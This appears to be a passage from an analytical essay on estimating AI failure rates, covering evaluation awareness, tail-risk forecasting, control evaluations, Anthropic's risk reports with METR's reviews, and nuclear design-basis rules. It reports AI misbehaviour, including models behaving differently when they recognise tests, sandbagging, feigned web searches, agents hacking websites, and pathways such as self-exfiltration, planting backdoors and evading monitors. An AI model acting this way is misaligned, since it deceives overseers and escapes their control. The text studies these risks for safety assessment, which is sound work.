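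Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that measure reliability. Red teams and difficult benchmarks rightly look for faults in cases where a model is likely to fail. But the share of these tests that a model fails doesn't estimate its failure rate in use, unless the tester knows how common each kind of case is and reweights the results. Counting faults doesn't help much either. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

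The 3/n limit also depends on the grader recognising every failure. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, a clean record of n tests supports a limit of only 6/n. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, the record supports no limit for that kind. The limit applies only to the version the developer tested. After an update, the old record counts only to the extent that the developer can show the change didn't matter.

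### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, whereas a flight computer can't distinguish a good simulator from an aircraft and wouldn't act differently if it could. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The model seemed to recognize most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

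A model that can recognise tests may not behave under test as it would in use. Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests, which would normally support a failure rate below 0.03%. If it recognised 99% of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 100 tests are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no upper limit. Running more tests of the same kind then makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

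That is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. GPT-5.2 was also answering a direct question about finished records, so its answer doesn't show that it had the thought while working. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they added reasoning about being evaluated, it took fewer. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such reasoning changed the answers only slightly, if at all.

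A developer could try to correct for recognition by measuring how often it happens. The usual method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This can mislead, as Donnelly and colleagues report. AISI found that, when asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Between the same two versions, the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who looked only at those remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks in safety tests with those in ordinary use, but accepts that a lack of remarks is no evidence that a model is unaware.

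Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models. In all six, the best classifier ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models represent the two kinds of prompt differently, but a correction would need to identify which tests a model recognised.

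To test whether any method can do this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gave them a label for each answer. They then tried ten simple classifiers and two other families of methods for reading a model's internal state, none of which had been trained on the symbol's meaning. No method consistently did better than chance, even though this model relied on conspicuous cues to recognise evaluations.

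A single correction factor for evaluation awareness may not exist. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness in open models and found that only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, so a model that scores low on one measure could score high on another.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can instead make tests that are hard to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. Because the conversations are a random sample of past use, the developer can also use the count to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can check the forecast then.

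The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Test awareness also fell close to its level in real traffic, to within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the study's measures.

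For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute this error to differences between their test software and the live service. Without those differences, they estimate, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. No confidence interval based on the number of conversations would have accounted for these differences.

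AI agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools that change over time. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues gave another model access to the original records and code and had it imitate the tools' responses. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

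The rule of three also applies to replay. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Past conversations also provide little evidence about failures that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that the old one lacked.

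### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A test that records only whether a model misbehaved leaves out how likely each prompt was to cause the misbehaviour. A model's answers vary, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each prompt in a small test, then use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

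Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions the extreme values follow a simple pattern, and Jones and colleagues assume

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest values in the test and then extend the curve to larger n. Here is an invented example in which −ln Q(n) halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

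| Number of prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful behavior, but the curve predicts that someone among 100,000 users will write a prompt that elicits it about one time in seven.

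In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

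To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key word. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case.

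Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for prompt sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked forecasts from 1,000 prompts to a billion, a factor of a million. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two ways the forecast can go wrong. The curve may bend beyond the tested range, or the test may miss a class of dangerous prompts. For example, if one prompt in 20,000 belongs to such a class, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them, but 100,000 prompts from users would include about five. The fitted curve would describe only the other prompts. The paper also found that, for one set of natural prompts, the highest scores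 in use were above the forecast. The shape of the tail is also hard to estimate from the data, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a procedure for catching false positives.

Later studies have mostly reduced the computation needed to measure rare probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weights each harmful answer by how likely the normal model is to give it relative to the unsafe one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the normal model and 1 in 10 from the unsafe one, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. On average, 500 samples from the unsafe model would contain about 50 such answers, while 500 from the normal model would probably contain none. In the paper's experiments, this method needed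 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

They also showed that testing a single answer per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary rewording had an even larger effect, raising the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A safety case that relies on a particular list of prompts could therefore misestimate the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude when the same requests are worded differently.

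Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%. This is a much easier test than a thousandfold extrapolation, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by searching for inputs that cause failures. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that, ordinary testing needs about 10 million samples. But failures cluster around certain inputs. In one set of school maths problems, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and then correcting for the oversampling, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156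 times fewer samples. They could make this correction because they had generated every problem from a template and knew exactly how common each number was. They also left out the models and templates that produced too few failures to study, which are the cases most like a very safe system.

A third method works with models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. For example, they find the most severe 10% of responses, generate prompts similar to those that produced them, and repeat the process with the new responses. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They used this method to estimate the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. However, a mathematical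 procedure generated the prompts, so nobody knows how often users would write anything like them. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour happens in use.

### Assuming the model is hostile

Tests of a model's behaviour are least convincing if the model might be hiding its intentions. In a control evaluation, the developer avoids having to judge those intentions by assuming that the model is hostile and measuring how often the safeguards around it would still prevent harm. Clymer and colleagues treat control as one of the main types of safety case argument. Suppose the safeguards fail against a hostile model 2% of the time. Someone who puts the chance of hostility at 1% would estimate the risk from a hostile model at 0.02%, and someone who puts it at 50% would estimate 1%. Both can accept 2% as an upper limit, because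 it is the risk if the model is certain to be hostile.

This has part of the appeal of a guarantee because it holds whatever the model's goals are, but it is still a probability bound. The 2% comes from trials in which a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. If 300 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the success rate of attacks like those the red team tried. If a stronger attack would work 20% of the time, 3,000 more failures by the weaker ones would lower the calculated limit to about 0.1%, but the real risk would still be 20%.

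The measured rate is only as reliable as the strongest attack in the evaluation. The developer needs evidence that the red team was at least as capable as a hostile model and tried as hard as one would. This becomes harder to show as models improve.

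## Adding up pathways to harm: Anthropic's risk reports and their reviews

A failure rate from a red-team exercise covers one set of safeguards and the attacks the red team tried. A company deciding whether to keep using a model has to consider every way the model might contribute to a disaster, and most of those have never happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries to add them up in its risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. The section on misalignment is the most formal part, and it is an expected-value argument throughout.

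### What goes into the total

Anthropic worries that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might falsify a result, and the company might then release a dangerous successor.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a computation can count as misaligned even if nobody can observe it, and that honest mistakes don't count.

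The quantity Anthropic wants to estimate is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It has three parts:

total = covered + uncovered + engineered.

Covered harm comes from unintended misalignment that acts through one of eight listed pathways. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could leave back doors in code for later models to use, or poison their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unmonitored inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments. Uncovered harm also comes from unintended misalignment, but through some other pathway. Engineered harm comes from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately introduced.

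Anthropic then divides covered harm by the type of misalignment behind it. Some misalignment is known, because there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it affects a broad range of inputs and so would probably show up in training or testing. It can also be context-dependent, meaning that it appears in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

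expected harm = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, which are true by definition and help only if somebody can estimate the terms. That is right, but the formulas are useful even when the estimates are poor, because a reviewer who thinks the total is too low has to say which factor is wrong.

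### What supports each factor

Anthropic rates the factors in words and defends the ratings in eight claims. Claim 1, which isn't a factor in the sum, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit harm.

| Quantity | Anthropic's rating | Main support | Relies on Claim 1 |
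|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of known misalignment | High | Observed cases | No |
| Harm from known misalignment | Low (Claim 2) | Judgement about the observed cases | Yes |
| Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | Very low (Claim 3) | Tests, experiments and experience with earlier models | Yes |
| Harm if it exists | Not rated | None | No |
| Share of that harm that safeguards miss | Somewhat low (Claim 6) | Judgement | Yes |
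| Chance of unknown context-dependent misalignment, times its harm | Low (Claim 4) | Judgement from experience | Yes |
| Share of known and context-dependent harm that safeguards miss | Low (Claim 5) | Tests of monitoring, and judgement | Yes |
| Harm through unlisted pathways | Low (Claim 7) | Judgement | No |
| Harm from engineered misalignment | Low (Claim 8) | Judgement | Partly |

Only the first row is a plain observation. Most of the others treat the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen something as evidence that it isn't there. This is sound only if Anthropic would have seen it if it were there, which is why Claim 1 is important.

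The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at several skills they would need in order to hide. They struggle to reason without writing the reasoning down, to leave things out of their written reasoning, to disguise their actions, and to misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught. These findings come from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and manipulate. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated these capabilities and that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false.

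For Claim 2, Anthropic looked at misbehaviour it knew about and concluded that the models were trying to do well at their assigned task, with no sign of a hidden aim. It made an exception for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which is inherently hard to detect. It also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving its Mythos 5 model at AISI.

For Claim 3, Anthropic combines four lines of evidence to reach a stronger conclusion than any of them supports alone. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour before release. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two: experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and how it trained the current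 models. Taking all four together, it considers such misalignment "very unlikely".

Combining the four lines of evidence this way is reasonable if they could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% chance that a model has the problem and runs four checks, each of which would miss it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the misses are independent, four clean results reduce the chance to about 0.1%. If the checks always miss together, the chance falls only to about 6%. A model's ability to hide its intentions would be a shared cause of error for at least two of Anthropic's four lines, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment.

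Claim 7, that the eight pathways are enough, rests on Anthropic having thought hard and found no others of comparable importance. Mowshowitz objects that the risks Anthropic has already planned for are a poor sample of the risks it will face. The eight would be better evidence if, like a held-out test set, they were problems that the company's safeguards were not designed around. He also cites a recent case that fits the list badly, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his account, most of the harm in the events leading up to the hack was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

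### When the factors share a cause

Claim 5 contains its own chain of reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to make many attempts to do serious damage, that many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, that the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then probably be able to limit the harm.

As an invented example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts and each has a 40% chance of being noticed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitors can't recognise this sort of behaviour at all. The chance of missing all 20 attempts is then just over 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the model made 200.

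Mowshowitz gives an example of a problem that went unnoticed despite many opportunities to catch it. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, about one in 47,000. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Because this was an evaluation, it doesn't measure the detection rate for everyday work inside the company, which Claim 5 depends on. But it does show that a problem can go undetected through many opportunities if nobody is looking for it.

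A shared cause can also raise the product of the three main factors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that unknown pervasive misalignment would do 100 units of harm if nothing stopped it. If the model lacks strong covert capabilities, there is a 0.5% chance that the misalignment is present, and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm. If the model has such capabilities, clean tests are much weaker evidence against misalignment, so the chance that it is present is 20%, and safeguards would fail to prevent 90% of the harm.

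Let the chance of strong covert capabilities be 5%. The average chance of misalignment is then

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%,

and the average share of harm that safeguards miss is

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%.

Multiplying these two averages by 100 gives an expected harm of 0.35 units. But the high values occur together, so the two cases have to be worked out separately and then added:

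0.95 × 0.5% × 20% × 100 + 0.05 × 20% × 90% × 100 = 0.095 + 0.9 = 0.995.

The correct answer is almost three times as large, and about 90% of it comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is false.

| Chance of strong covert capabilities | Harm from multiplying the averages | Correct expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 3.68 |

Anthropic's formula correctly uses the share of harm that safeguards would miss *if the misalignment exists*, which in the 5% case is 67% rather than 23.5%. Estimating this share requires assuming that the tests have already failed to find a badly misaligned model, then judging how well the remaining safeguards would work against it. Anthropic does lower its confidence at this step, claiming only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm (Claim 6). Mowshowitz rejects even that, arguing that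 pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped mitigation too.

Ratings in words make this kind of error hard to spot. If "low" means 10%, two low factors multiply to 1%, but if it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%. Two readers could agree with every rating and still disagree about the product by a factor of a hundred.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models stayed nearly the same for about a year before it rose. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and the evidence was strongest against pathways that need long, reliable work without detection. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the pilot report's rating as "very low but not negligible". It was written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's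 reports. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current policy, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5 and Model 2.

Anthropic says that its claims still support "very low" for covered harm, but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The Hugging Face attack also made Anthropic less confident in one part of Claim 3, the argument from experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

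Arithmetic alone can require a company to raise an expected value because of uncertainty, even if it adds no safety margin. Suppose its best estimate of some risk is 0.1%, and it then decides there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. Its best estimate hasn't changed, but its expected risk is now 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the original figure. The increase is this large because, when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much further above it than below it.

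Mowshowitz gives a simpler reason for the higher rating. Anthropic rates engineered harm as low in Claim 8, and no part of the sum can be negative, so the total must be at least low.

The February and August ratings also rely on different definitions of sabotage. Anthropic's February definition included damage that a model does inadvertently, including through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August definition excluded honest mistakes. The rating went up even though the definition had become narrower, so anyone comparing only the wording of the two ratings would underestimate the change.

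In February, Anthropic defined severity in relative terms, saying it was prioritising sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Anthropic reasons that the expected harm from a 50% increase is about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. This makes it possible to add the harm from an act with no immediate victims to the other harms, but the result then depends on a second estimate, of how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

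### The "strong argument" standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires the risk reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. For misalignment in high-stakes settings, the policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

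While the danger is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rely mostly on what the models can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that the models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people. The policy sets no numerical limit for the result.

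Although "will not carry out sabotage" is worded as a guarantee, Anthropic says only that it expects to keep meeting this standard. It adds that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving technology" that may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. It makes a similar reservation about chemical and biological weapons because attackers keep adapting. In both cases, a guarantee is hard to give because an opponent, or a possible one, responds to the safeguards. The prefunded account could withstand such an opponent because its limit didn't depend on what the agent chose to do, but Anthropic's case depends on the opponent's choices in several places.

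The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now says this could make the world less safe, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The February report therefore assessed both how much risk Anthropic's models add to that from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It concluded that Anthropic's work passes a societal cost-benefit test.

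In its expected-value argument, Anthropic first estimates a risk, then weighs it against benefits that include its own influence on the industry. Someone could accept every rating in the report and still reject the conclusion because they doubt the benefits.

Anthropic sees a weakness in requiring strong arguments without defining "strong", since developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers have to make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. For now, outside review is the closest thing to that.

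### What METR found in its reviews

METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is separate from the first Risk Report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other unpublished material. METR also used its own measurement of the length of tasks the model could complete, and early results from its unreleased tests.

In that review, from March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and thought several supporting subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, which it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and concluded that there might be more. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

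The May review covered a different threat, that AI could automate research and development so quickly that it upsets the balance of power between countries or helps a misaligned model cause a catastrophe. In February, Anthropic had rated this risk very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the rating was based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about what the model could do.

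A survey of 16 people can't establish much. Even if they had been a random sample of staff and had all given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR also criticised the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced every researcher.

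METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

So in both reviews METR accepted the rating partly because of what happened after release. Millions of people outside Anthropic had tried Opus 4.6 by the time METR finished, but outsiders won't have the same experience with Model 2. When only the developer's staff use a model, reviewers can't draw on evidence from public use, so they have to rely more on the written argument and their access to internal records.

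Reviewers' access varied a great deal. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

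Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Without that disclosure, readers couldn't tell whether a short review had been redacted.

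### Two verdicts on automated research

METR came closest to contradicting Anthropic in the November review. The disagreement is about a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic reworded between its two reports. A developer crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. A developer also crosses it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend is likely to lead to still faster progress.

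Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would fall well short of doubling progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as the computing power available for experiments.

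| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model 2 |
| Anthropic's view of its abilities | Far from fully automating research | Research significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| Anthropic's verdict on the risk | Very low | Low |
| Anthropic's verdict on the threshold | Not reached | Not reached, with less confidence |
| METR's verdict on the risk | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate | Low |
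| METR's verdict on the threshold | Not the focus of the review | Models had plausibly crossed it by July |

AI became part of most of Anthropic's technical work between the two reports. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. But Model 2 was ahead by only about a month's normal progress on a general index of capabilities.

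METR and Anthropic could look at much the same facts and disagree about the threshold because it depends on comparing actual progress with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. In its wider assessment of research at Anthropic, published the same day as its review, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

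METR calls crossing the threshold an early warning and still rated the risk from the July models as low, so crossing it doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become likely. But thresholds are useful mainly because a company commits to them before it knows whether its models will cross them. Mowshowitz expects developers to revise or work around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway.

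### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks more on capability thresholds than on a sum of expected harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches one.

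Thresholds like these determine when a developer must present an argument, but not how it should estimate the remaining risk. A developer could satisfy either framework with a factored estimate like Anthropic's, and reviewers could then ask the same questions about shared causes.

Comparing companies is easier when one reviewer examines them all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over a single four-week period, it examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. This is close to one of Anthropic's eight pathways, persistent rogue deployment inside the company, so a pathway from one developer's risk model can also be used to assess its competitors.

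## How nuclear, aviation and road-vehicle regulators combine the two

Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of disasters that have hardly ever happened. Since the 1970s they have come to expect two analyses of each plant: a guarantee that it can withstand a fixed list of accidents, and an estimate of how often any kind of accident analysts can identify would damage the reactor. Aviation and road-vehicle rules also combine guarantees with estimates, in different ways.

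### The accidents a nuclear plant must withstand

The list of accidents is the plant's design basis. Engineers assume that each accident on the list happens and calculate its consequences, which must stay within set limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits, for example, the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding, the pressure in the containment building and the radiation dose at the site boundary, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports a dose limit near the plant of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over two hours, which is about 80 years of natural background radiation for an average American.

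This has the form of a guarantee, with B set at 25 rem. The region consists of the listed accidents and deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how the plant and the people in it behave. According to Trimble (2001), in *A Regulatory View of Deterministic Safety Analysis in the Nuclear Industry*, British inspectors look for an analysis that starts each fault with the plant in the worst state its operating rules allow. Engineers work out what would happen if no control or safety equipment responded, then choose safety systems to stop the fault and check that these would be enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), the British regulator's guide for its inspectors, adds that equipment outside the formal defences should be assumed either to freeze or to keep working, whichever makes the accident worse.

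The safety systems must also meet the single-failure criterion, which means no single random failure within them may prevent them from performing their safety function. Suppose a plant needs one diesel generator to run its cooling pumps when the power grid fails. It must have at least two, in case one doesn't start. If the operating rules let the plant run while a generator is away for repair, it must have three, because the grid could fail during the repair and one of the remaining two might not start.

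Applying this rule doesn't require an estimate of how often generators fail. Cunningham, in *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making*, describes it as a qualitative way of making safety systems highly reliable. Its weakness is that it covers only one random failure at a time, whereas dirty fuel in a shared tank could stop all three generators.

Pessimistic assumptions leave a margin between the calculated consequences and the likely ones. If engineers calculate that the cladding could reach 1,100°C in some accident, the plant meets the American limit of 1,204°C, and the real cladding would probably stay cooler than calculated. Such margins can help in accidents that nobody planned for. Trimble cites Three Mile Island, the American plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. Its designers had not allowed for burning hydrogen in the containment building, but the building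 was strong enough to withstand it. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that pessimistic analysis can sometimes lead to a less suitable design than realistic analysis would.

### Probabilities at the edge of the design basis

Under the British guide, whether an accident goes on the list depends largely on its frequency. The design basis should generally include faults that would start more often than about once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards as severe as a 1-in-10,000-year event. The threshold for natural hazards is less strict because there is too little data to work out what a rarer earthquake or flood would be like. An operator can leave out a fault that would do little harm even without protection. It can also leave out a few very severe failures, such as a burst reactor pressure vessel, if no practical protection exists and the operator can make a special case that the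 failure won't happen.

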